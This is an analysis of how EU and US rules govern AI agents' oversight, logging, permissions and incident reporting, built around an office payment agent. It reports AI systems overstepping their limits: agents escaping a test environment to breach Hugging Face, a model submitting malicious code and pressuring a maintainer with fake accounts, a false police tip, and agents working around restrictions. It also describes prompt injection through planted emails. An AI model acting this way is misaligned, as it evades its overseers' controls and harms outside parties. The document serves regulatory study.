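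The context shown with a request may matter more than which requests are selected for review. In Yan's experiment, this selection did not improve decisions. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found that developers who inspect diffs, which show what changed in the code, were less likely to approve four types of sensitive action without close review. A payment request could similarly show the supplier's old and new account numbers side by side, though nobody has yet shown that this works for office agents.

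### When agents act too fast to follow

*The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) objects that Article 14 assumes people can understand an agent's behaviour and halt or reverse its actions. Agents may act much faster than their overseers can follow, some transactions cannot be undone, and there may be no clear safe state to return to. The paper cites Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which deleted a live production environment in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour regional outage. It also argues that Article 14 relies too much on human attention and too little on technical means such as anomaly detection.

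The criticism of the stop button is sound, but it overstates how much Article 14 depends on human attention. Paragraph 3 requires measures that match the system's autonomy and lets the provider build them into the system, so they can include automatic ones. A host could hold each payment for an hour, or stop the agent when it makes more payments than usual. This gives people time to react, and the delay does little harm if the invoices are due next week. Such measures help less with an IT agent that has to restart a failed server at once, so there the employer must rely more on limiting what the agent can do.

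The provider also has to decide what counts as a safe state. If an administrator stops the office agent after it has paid three of ten invoices, the money for those three is gone. A reasonable safe state would leave no request pending and no token valid, and would include a list of the completed payments so that nobody repeats them. The provider cannot assume that the agent will hand over control when it should. The EDPS warns that a system may not do so in unusual situations, even when it detects high uncertainty, unless its designers have built in a mechanism for this.

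### When the overseer takes the blame

Another objection is that oversight can make people answerable for harm they had no realistic chance of preventing. Melanie Fink, a professor of European law who wrote a commentary on Article 14, studies this problem in public authorities. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), she argues that civil servants may be formally accountable for AI-assisted decisions they lack the understanding or time to influence, which amounts to "setting the human up for failure".

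Fink assesses whether oversight is effective by the overseer's authority, her understanding of the system and her working environment. A clerk who approves 200 payments in a morning may have full authority to refuse them and understand the agent well, but her working environment makes careful review impossible, and she will still be recorded as the approver if one of the payments goes to a fraudster.

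The AI Act partly addresses this, because Article 26(2) requires the deployer to provide overseers with competence, authority and support. An employer that gives its overseer too little time to do the job well may itself be in breach. But the duty applies only to high-risk systems, so it does not protect the clerk who approves the office agent's payments, and employers can still blame an employee internally. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three arrangements: trivial monitoring, a single human action at the end of a process, and close interaction between people and the AI. It argues that any such arrangement involves a trade-off between attributing legal responsibility and explaining the system technically. Human approval at the end of a process may therefore identify someone to hold responsible without clarifying why the agent acted as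 it did.

Fink proposes defining the goal of oversight in advance and giving people tasks they can do well. People are poor at checking the accuracy of an algorithm's output, but they can listen to those affected by a decision. An HR officer who hears complaints from rejected applicants and can reopen their cases may therefore achieve more than one who confirms every ranking. She would still need an employer that welcomes corrections. The EDPS describes experiments with 1,400 professionals in which participants were no more likely to follow an AI system's fair recommendations than its unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

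Leiden University also reports Fink's warning that human oversight should not become an excuse to reduce other safeguards. An employer should therefore keep the payment limit and the check on account numbers even if a clerk approves every payment.

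## Logging and record-keeping under both instruments

If a clerk approves an agent's payment to a fraudster, the employer needs a record of what the agent did, for whom and why. The AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems and mostly doesn't specify what the logs must contain. The AI RMF also covers ordinary office agents, but it recommends monitoring without specifying what to log.

### What a high-risk system has to record

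Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. This duty starts with the other high-risk rules, so not before December 2027. The logs must make it possible to record events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, for instance when an administrator connects the recruitment agent to the personnel files
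- the provider's post-market monitoring, in which it tracks how the system performs after sale
- the deployer's own monitoring under Article 26(5)

As in Article 9, "risk" here means a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, so a payment to the wrong supplier usually does not count.

Article 12 specifies the contents of a log only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must show at least when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input data that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP, mistakenly presents this list as a general minimum.

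Article 12 governs how the provider designs the system, and it does not expressly forbid a deployer from switching logging off. However, the provider's instructions can forbid it, and switching logging off would then breach Article 26(1).

### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that their high-risk systems generate automatically, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with the records that financial services law requires.

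Each duty covers logs only "to the extent" that they are under the party's control. If the software company hosts the recruitment agent and the employer sees only a dashboard, the software company must keep the logs. If the employer runs the agent on its own servers, the employer must keep them, and if both hold copies, both must. An employer could therefore comply with Article 26(6) while holding almost no logs. Article 13 helps a little by requiring the instructions for use to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret logs. An employer that expects to need the logs should still secure access to them by contract, including access after it changes supplier.

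Six months may also be too short. An applicant whom the agent rejects in January might not learn until September that it ranked parents lower, and by then the employer may have deleted the logs. Where a foreseeable harm is irreversible, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft European standard on logging from May 2026, would require logs to be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

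### Monitoring under the AI RMF

Three subcategories of the AI RMF cover similar ground, and none sets a retention period.

| Subcategory | Outcome | For the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 2.4 | The organisation monitors the system's functionality and behaviour in production | The employer watches the number and size of payments |
| Measure 2.8 | It examines and documents risks to transparency and accountability | The employer notes that nobody can tell the agent's payments from an employee's |
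| Manage 4.1 | It carries out a plan for monitoring after deployment, which covers user feedback, appeal and override, incident response, recovery, change management and decommissioning | A supplier can complain about a missing payment, and somebody can trace it |

An employer could achieve Measure 2.4 by keeping a daily count of payments and deleting each count after a week. Manage 4.1 is harder to achieve without detailed logs, because an employer can hardly respond to an incident it cannot reconstruct. But the employer decides how detailed the logs need to be.

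### One payment in two logs

Suppose an employee asks the office agent to pay the week's invoices. One is for 1,200 euros, and the message that carries it asks for payment to a new account. The employee confirms the payment. A week later the real supplier complains that it has received nothing. The ordinary logs of the mail and payment systems might contain these entries:

| Time | System | Entry |
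|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Mail | office-agent opened message 4471 |
| 10:02:40 | Payments | office-agent requested transfer of €1,200 to account ending 0932; token valid |
| 10:09:06 | Payments | Transfer completed |

These entries are accurate but do not explain the loss, because they would look the same if the agent had misread the invoice or if a colleague had asked it to pay a friend. An investigator needs a fuller record. The office agent is not high-risk, so the last column shows what Article 12 would require of a high-risk agent that produced the same record.

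| Question | Entry in the fuller record | Required by Article 12? |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, and when? | The three entries above | Yes |
| Who asked, and for what? | Employee 118, 10:01:52: "Pay the invoices that came in this week" | The request, probably; her identity, unclear |
| Which agent acted? | Office agent 7, with the versions of its software and model and a list of its tools | The versions, probably; the individual agent, unclear |
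| Under what authority? | A token for one payment of €1,200 to this account, issued on behalf of employee 118 and valid for ten minutes | Unclear |
| What content prompted the action? | Message 4471, from an outside sender, with the sentence that gives the new account | Probably |
| What did the access check decide? | Held the payment: above €500, account not on file | Probably |
| Who approved what? | Employee 118, 10:09:05; the screen showed the supplier's name and the amount but no account number | Unclear |

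The last row reveals the mistake. The access check worked, but the approval screen left out the one detail that had changed.

Article 12 plainly requires only the first row, because the agent's actions are events on any sensible reading of the article. Whether it requires the other rows depends on its three purposes. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the Act, recommends logging each run of the model with its accompanying information, partly to identify inputs that cause unwanted behaviour. Under that recommendation, the log should include message 4471 or at least a reference to it.

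The CEN draft supports some of the remaining rows. It interprets traceability under Article 12 as the ability to verify from the logs that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log therefore needs to include the software version. It probably also needs to include the request, since "list the ten best applicants" may be the only evidence that someone used a mail assistant for recruitment. Neither check requires knowing who made the request or who approved the result.

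A provider could add that Article 12 requires logs to name human reviewers only for biometric identification, so the legislature evidently did not want those names in every log. The counterargument is that the biometric list is a minimum for one kind of system, while the three logging purposes apply to all. A deployer can't properly monitor how its staff use an agent if the log does not identify them.

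*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* goes further, arguing that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors do not satisfy Article 12 for high-risk work that people and AI do together. It contends that many serious failures come from unclear roles, faulty delegation or poor oversight, which such logs miss. The misdirected payment supports the point about missed failures, but the legal conclusion is less secure because Article 12 does not mention delegation and refers to oversight only in its provisions on deployer monitoring and biometric systems.

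### An agent that uses a person's login

The record above assumes that the agent has its own identity. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), this assumption often fails. Members of the group behind it report that private equity firms let AI assistants log in as partners to examine documents for mergers and acquisitions, and that agents at some insurance companies make claims decisions while logged in as human adjusters. In both cases, the logs attribute the agent's actions to the person.

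When an agent acts under a person's account, it is harder to detect if that account is stolen. Security software looks for departures from the person's usual behaviour, and an agent that makes thousands of requests an hour under the same account distorts that pattern.

Article 12 covers the logs of the AI system, but not those of the mail or payment system that the agent uses. If the host software keeps a complete log, an investigator can compare it with the payment system's log. A payment that appears in both came from the agent, while one that appears only in the payment system's log came from the employee or somebody who stole her password. There may be no host log if the agent is not high-risk, in which case the investigator has to rely on the employee's account of who made the payment.

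### A chain of agents across several companies

When agents delegate to one another, the record can be incomplete even if every login is valid. Surapani and colleagues call this the attribution gap, where a system authenticates a request but nobody can trace it to a task that a person authorised. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments.

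Suppose the translation firm's agent, which the checking agent called for help with the Polish contract, uses an outside dictionary service. That service may record only the translation agent as its caller. To reconstruct the chain, an investigator has to match logs in different formats and find the original task, which an agent along the way may have summarised. Some companies may also have deleted their part of the logs. The AI Act does little to help, because each party has to keep only the logs it controls, and a company whose agent is not high-risk does not have to keep any.

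Even complete logs may not reveal a violation if each company reads only its own. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a bank that must keep its advisory and trading sides apart. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent, whose answer contains related information. Neither agent has broken a rule by itself, and the breach is visible only to someone who reads both logs.

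A shared vocabulary would make this easier. PROV-DM, a standard from the web standards body W3C, can record that one party "acted on behalf of" another, and Surapani and colleagues point out that tracing these links back to the start gives the delegation chain. They also describe designs in which every agent adds a signed entry to a chain that later parties cannot alter without being detected. Such designs work only if every company takes part, so an employer would have to require them in its contracts.

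The volume of data is another obstacle, since one task may involve dozens of calls and thousands of retrieved documents. One proposal is to keep full records of high-risk actions and summaries of the rest. If this scheme treated all of the office agent's reading as low-risk, the summary might omit the message that prompted the payment. The host should at least keep a reference to everything the model read before the payment request.

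### An agent on a private computer

Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, objects that Article 12 implicitly assumes a central provider that controls the logs. Zhang argues that someone who runs an agent on her own machine is provider, deployer and overseer at once. This is not quite right for a person who uses a purchased agent privately, because she did not develop it and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. If the agent is high-risk, its provider must still build in the logging, but neither the provider nor the user has a duty to keep logs that exist only on her laptop.

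If she uses the agent for her employer's work instead, the employer is the deployer because the system is used under its authority. But it is doubtful whether the employer controls a log on her private laptop. An employer that lets staff run a high-risk agent on their own laptops should have the log copied to its own systems.

Zhang also built PunkGo, a program that sits between an agent and the computer and records what the agent does. It calculates a short code, or hash, from each entry and combines the hashes in pairs until one remains. Changing any entry changes this final hash. Proving that an entry belongs to a log of 10,000 entries takes 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes. In Zhang's tests, the median delay per action was under 1.3 milliseconds, which is too short to be a reason for not keeping such a log.

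PunkGo protects the log against the agent but not against the owner of the computer. Anyone with full administrative rights can stop the program and rebuild the log with different entries. An employee who wanted to blame the agent for a payment she made could do this, unless the employer regularly stored a copy of the final hash elsewhere.

### Logs that contain personal data

The fuller record of the payment contains an employee's request and a stranger's email. A similar log for the recruitment agent would contain passages from CVs, perhaps including details of illness or family. Logs that are more useful to investigators are likely to hold more personal data. The six-month minimum retention period in Articles 19 and 26(6) applies unless EU data protection law provides otherwise.

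The host could record only each message's number and hash. The hash would show whether a stored message is the one the agent read, but it cannot restore a deleted message. The employer could instead keep the full text in a separate store that only investigators may open. Removing names is a weaker option, since a CV often identifies its author even without a name, and people investigating discrimination may need to know who the applicants were.

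Logs need their own access control. If the office agent can search its own logs, the confused deputy problem returns, because an old entry may contain a salary that the agent could reveal to a user who isn't allowed to see it. The agent also should not be able to edit or delete its logs.

### The draft logging standards

Two standards are meant to make these duties more precise, but neither gives a presumption of compliance in December 2026. The European one, CEN's draft prEN 18229-1, went to enquiry on 28 May 2026, and the catalogue lists 30 May 2027 as its publication date. It now covers only logging. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists transparency and human oversight as separate drafts, prEN 18229-2 and prEN 18229-3.

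The draft defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that does not occur, such as an approval that never arrives. It would also require providers to keep reassessing which events to log. But its table of contents has no heading on agents, tool calls or delegation.

ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard, is further along. National bodies voted on a draft between November 2025 and February 2026, and the standard had reached the final draft stage by June, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). The earlier draft, which CEN and CENELEC are processing in parallel as a European standard, lists users' requests, their outcomes, potential attacks and human intervention as triggers for a log entry. These triggers would cover more of the payment record than Article 12 clearly does, though neither text has a category for the token or the delegation behind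 it.

Smith explains that ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical content and prEN 18229-1 ties it to the Act. prEN 18229-1 makes at least part of ISO/IEC 24970 a requirement, so the international standard will matter even though it creates no presumption of conformity by itself. If prEN 18229-1 appears on schedule, providers of Annex III systems will have about six months to adapt their logs before Article 12 applies.

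## Rules for model makers and the reporting of agent incidents

The AI Act's rules on oversight and logging apply to AI systems, such as the recruitment agent. A separate chapter covers the general-purpose AI model inside an agent and binds the model's maker, which is the laboratory in the office example. The chapter's duties, which include reporting serious incidents, have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Since several incidents with agents in 2026, lawyers and the Commission have disagreed about whether these duties cover tests that a laboratory runs before it releases a model.

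### What every model maker has to document

Article 53 requires the maker of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation for the AI Office and to inform companies that build the model into their own systems. The maker must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. The European Commission notes that open-source models can be exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

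The information that model makers must give to companies building on the model matters most for permissions. It has to give those companies a good understanding of what the model can do and where it fails, which should include how well it resists instructions planted in emails. The software company can use this to decide which tools to offer. But Article 53 gives the employer no right to this information unless the employer builds its own agent on the model.

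### When a model poses systemic risk

Makers of models with systemic risk, which broadly means a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, have further duties. The Commission's examples of such risks include cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

Under Article 51, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A common rule of thumb estimates this number as 6 × parameters × training tokens (the word fragments a model processes). A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it would need 1.2 × 10^25, and the presumption would apply. Its maker would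 have to notify the Commission but could argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII. Point (e) covers the model's capabilities, including its level of autonomy and the tools it has access to. The Commission says such factors "can be decisive". The 100-billion-parameter model could therefore be designated if it can work for hours without help and operate many kinds of software. Point (e) makes little difference for the largest models because they already exceed the threshold.

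The Annex XIII criteria for systemic risk apply to the model, so the permissions one customer gives an agent do not change the model's status. The same model might run one agent that can only read mail and another that can pay any sum.

### What the Code of Practice asks about agents

Under Article 55, the maker of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate its systemic risks. The maker must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its infrastructure against attack. It can show that it complies by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

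The European Commission picks out several passages of that chapter as relevant to agents.

| Passage | What it asks of the model maker | Example for the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 5.1, point 7 | Use appropriate safety measures, such as techniques for safe interaction among agents | It gives its model an identifier that other companies' agents can check |
| Appendix 1.3.1, point 5 | Consider the model's ability to operate autonomously | It studies how long the model works without help |
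| Appendix 1.3.1, point 7 | Consider its ability to plan over long periods | It tests whether the model can pursue a goal over several days |
| Appendix 1.3.3, point 1 | Consider its access to tools, computing power and physical systems | It examines what changes when the model can run code |
| Appendix 1.3.3, point 4 | Consider the level of human oversight | It compares use with and without approval of each action |
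| Appendix 1.3.3, point 12 | Consider interactions with other AI models and systems | It tests several agents together |
| Appendix 3.2, second paragraph | Test the model with tools and scaffolding that match expected use and the abilities of likely misusers | It tests the model with mail and payment tools as well as in a chat window |

Most of these passages cover what the maker should consider when assessing risk. Measure 5.1 covers safety measures, but the techniques for agents are only one of its examples, and a signatory may choose others. A maker could follow every passage and still sell its model to customers who give the model unlimited access to their files.

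The Code also requires signatories to decide who within the company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that Measure 8.1 divides this responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A sensible allocation for an agent test would name the person who owns the risk that the agent gets out of the test environment.

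None of this restricts the permissions that a deployer grants. If the employer connects the office agent to the personnel files, neither the employer nor the laboratory breaches Article 53 or 55. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, likewise says that the Commission's stricter line on model makers gives no new duties to companies that build products on Claude or GPT. That stricter line could still affect them, because the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model their agents depend on. Cornelißen recommends testing a second provider or a self-hosted model in advance.

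### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity abilities in an environment with limited internet access. Agents built on two of the models escaped the environment and broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said, as quoted by the broadcaster DW, that the models sought internet access "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

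Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. It had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models had carried out the attack.

OpenAI had restricted the agents' network access, but the agents got around the restriction. In their October practices, NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to assume, when designing security controls, that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. An allowlist for an office agent also depends on the software that enforces it.

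As the victim, Hugging Face had no duty under the AI Act to report the breach. The duties that applied were OpenAI's, as the maker of the models, under Article 55. But Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system is on the market or in service. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules, because the model was unreleased, the test was internal, and Article 55(1)(c) applies to makers of models already on the market. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry agrees that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of reporting by Euronews.

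There is a good argument that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, identify the two models involved as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that Sol was a released product available in Europe, so OpenAI already had duties to secure it and report serious incidents. The exemption covers testing before release, not further tests of a model already on sale. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also conclude that the incident was reportable, but that future ones may not be.

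The Act would be much harder to apply to an escape that involved only unreleased models. A Commission official told Euronews that the AI Office won't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but can do so if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison explains why the Commission wants the power, but under Article 2(8), whether the Act applies depends on whether the model was on the market, with no exception for tests that go wrong.

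*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* notes that the exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment, a definition that fits an unplanned escape poorly. Article 55(1)(b) helps the Commission more, since it requires makers to assess systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use. But it can hardly apply to a model that Article 2(8) excludes.

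### The British test and Anthropic's October report

Also in July, the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and safeguards against cyber misuse off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute described the case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) and says that no harm resulted.

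The institute ran the agent but did not make the model, so Articles 53 and 55 did not apply to it. Anthropic had duties under Article 55 if Mythos 5 was on the EU market and posed systemic risk. The testing exemption would not release Anthropic from those duties, and it would have to consider the test result when assessing the model's risks. Anthropic probably did not have to report a serious incident, because the Act's definition requires actual harm. If Mythos 5 was not on the EU market, the test was probably exempt. The live internet connection makes this test look more like real-world testing than the one in the OpenAI case, but a security test is not obviously a test of the model's intended purpose.

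On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the site marked it as spam.

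Haiku 4.5 was already on sale, so the testing exemption should not cover it. Article 53 applied to Anthropic as its maker, and Article 55 applied if the model posed systemic risk. Even then, a tip that the site treated as spam is unlikely to be a serious incident. The Act's preamble says the rules should not apply to unreleased models that a laboratory uses internally, provided that the use is not essential to a product for others and does not affect people's rights. A false murder tip that names a real person could affect that person's rights.

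In these incidents, the organisation running the test or using the model internally decided the agents' permissions. The AI Act's rules for model makers required OpenAI and Anthropic to manage the risks of the models the rules covered, but no article specified which websites the agents could reach.

### What the Commission has done

Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to demand information from model makers (Article 91) and to evaluate their models and require access to them (Article 92). It can also order a maker to reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93). Cornelißen notes that the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue with the maker before issuing such an order, and can make the maker's commitments binding. Under Article 101, it can fine a maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine makers for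 incorrect or misleading answers.

The Hugging Face breach happened before these powers began. The duties under Article 55 were already in force, but OpenAI could challenge a fine for conduct that predates the power to impose it.

Cornelißen reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to more than 30 makers at the end of August. The requests did not go to every maker because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny says these concerned the Hugging Face breach and a separate case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. The companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office had found them insufficient.

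In November, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By early December, according to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

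### Which incidents model makers have to report

Article 55(1)(c) requires makers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Commission has published a template for these reports. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

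The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

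A break-in at another company is on this list only if it causes one of these harms. Under the Code of Practice, however, signatories should make a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. The deadline is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for the other harms.

In practice, the threshold for reporting is unclear. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. It filed no formal report on an incident in May, when its agents targeted the software registry RubyGems. Independent researchers say the agents tried to exploit a security flaw, but OpenAI says it could not confirm this. Sources disagree on whether OpenAI reported another incident, in which agents used a German-language website as a message board. Euractiv says it did not, while Cornelißen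 says the Commission confirmed to Reuters that it had received a report. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may interpret "serious incident" fairly narrowly.

### Reports about high-risk systems

Article 73 uses the same definition of a serious incident for high-risk AI systems, but the system's provider must report to the national market surveillance authority. The deadline is 15 days, or sooner if the incident involves a death or disrupts critical infrastructure. In practice, the duty takes effect when the other high-risk rules do.

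A deployer has a related duty under Article 26(5). If the employer finds that the recruitment agent has illegally ranked parents lower, the employer must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. This duty does not cover the ordinary office agent, even if that agent sends the whole salary list to a stranger.

The Commission consulted on draft guidance for Article 73 between September and November 2025 (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, 2025). Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* objects that the draft assumes a single agent, a single failure and a simple chain of causes. This would be a problem if a translation agent slightly changed the meaning of a job reference, a second agent summarised it and a recruitment agent then rejected the applicant. Each provider could describe its agent's contribution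 as minor, and perhaps none would report the incident.

### The voluntary US practices

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The advice on preparation includes limiting agents' access. The last three headings cover coordination with affected parties, notification of the government and publication.

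In an "SI control incident", an agent significantly oversteps the limits on its task or compromises human oversight, without direction from its operator or an attacker. It can occur during development, evaluation or use, and need not affect anyone outside the organisation. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

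This definition depends on the cause, while the AI Act's depends on the harm.

| Point | Article 55(1)(c) | Article 73 | US practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Makers of models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk systems | Organisations that train or test highly capable agents |
| Legal force | Binding since August 2025 | Binding in practice from December 2027 | Voluntary |
| Testing before release | Disputed | Only planned real-world testing | Covered |
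| Incident without harm | No report required | No report required | Covered |
| Action caused by an attacker | Covered if serious harm results | Covered if serious harm results | Not a control incident |

The US practices therefore cover the situations where the AI Act is weakest. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) describes them as aimed especially at models before deployment and models with reduced safeguards. On the facts OpenAI has given, the Hugging Face breach is clearly a control incident, whether or not OpenAI's models were on sale.

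For ordinary deployers, the exclusion of attacks matters more. If a planted email makes the office agent send out the salary list, the employer should treat this as a cybersecurity incident, not a control incident. If the agent searches the personnel files on its own initiative to speed up an approval, that could be a control incident even if nobody outside the company is affected. An employer that records only control incidents would miss the planted email, which may well be the more common problem. It would also miss the recruitment agent's bias against parents, since the agent may have stayed within its task.

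NIST's work on incidents is broader. Its report IR 8621, from a workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST lists updating its general incident response guide, SP 800-61, as future work. It also plans to clarify how model developers, deployers and users should divide responsibility for an incident. In the office example, that could help the laboratory, the software company and the employer agree on who should investigate a wrong payment.

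## Other laws that limit what an agent may access

The AI Act sets no limit on what an ordinary office agent may access, and NIST's guidance is voluntary. But data protection and cybersecurity laws already require employers in the EU to control access. Legislators wrote these laws mainly with people and conventional software in mind. In the United States, comparable duties depend more on the sector, the state or a contract.

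Suppose an advertising agency with 120 employees lets its office agent read its inbox, open its personnel files and send email. Someone posing as a supplier sends a query with an instruction planted in it, and the agent follows the instruction and emails a stranger a list of every employee's name, salary and bank account. The agent is not high-risk, so Article 15 of the AI Act does not apply.

### Four EU laws with rules on access

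The law firm Steptoe names four other EU laws on data or security that may apply to agents. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of digital products. The NIS2 directive covers cybersecurity in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers finance.

| Law | Main provisions on access | Whom they bind | Start date |
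|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Articles 5(1)(c), 25 and 32 | Organisations that decide how to use personal data; for security, also those that process it for them | 25 May 2018 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Annex I, Part I, point 2(d) | Manufacturers of digital products | 11 December 2027 (reporting duties: 11 September 2026) |
| NIS2 | Article 21(2)(i) | "Essential" and "important" entities, through national law | 18 October 2024, though many member states were late |
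| DORA | Article 9(4)(c) | Banks, insurers and other financial entities | 17 January 2025 |

A second proposal from the Digital Omnibus package would amend three of these laws. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) lists the GDPR, NIS2 and DORA in its title, but not the Cyber Resilience Act. The changes to NIS2 and DORA mainly concern how companies report incidents. The proposed changes to the GDPR were more contentious, and the Council's first compromise dropped several of them, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Council published its position in June, but Parliament had not yet done so when the law firm NautaDutilh reviewed the negotiations in its own *The Digital Omnibus*. The existing rules stay in force until the Council and Parliament agree.

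### The GDPR and the salary list

The advertising agency decides why and how to use its employees' data, so it is the controller under the GDPR. The software company is usually a processor. It handles the data on the agency's behalf and has its own duty to keep the data secure.

Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. Paying suppliers does not require the salary list. The agency might need the list for another purpose, such as answering the HR officer's questions about pay, but that would justify access only for her questions.

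Article 25(2) requires the controller to ensure that, by default, its systems process only the personal data necessary for each purpose. The duty expressly covers how accessible the data is, so it applies to an agent's permissions. The agency can therefore breach it by leaving the personnel files open to the agent for every task, even if nobody sends a malicious email.

Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art and the cost. A leak does not prove a breach of this duty, but the controller has to prove that its measures were appropriate, as the EU's Court of Justice held in a 2023 case about hackers who stole data from Bulgaria's tax agency. The advertising agency would find this difficult, because prompt injection is a well-known attack and withholding the permission would have cost very little. Article 32(4) requires people with access to personal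 data to act only on the controller's instructions, but it covers only natural persons, so it applies to the employee who uses the agent and not to the agent.

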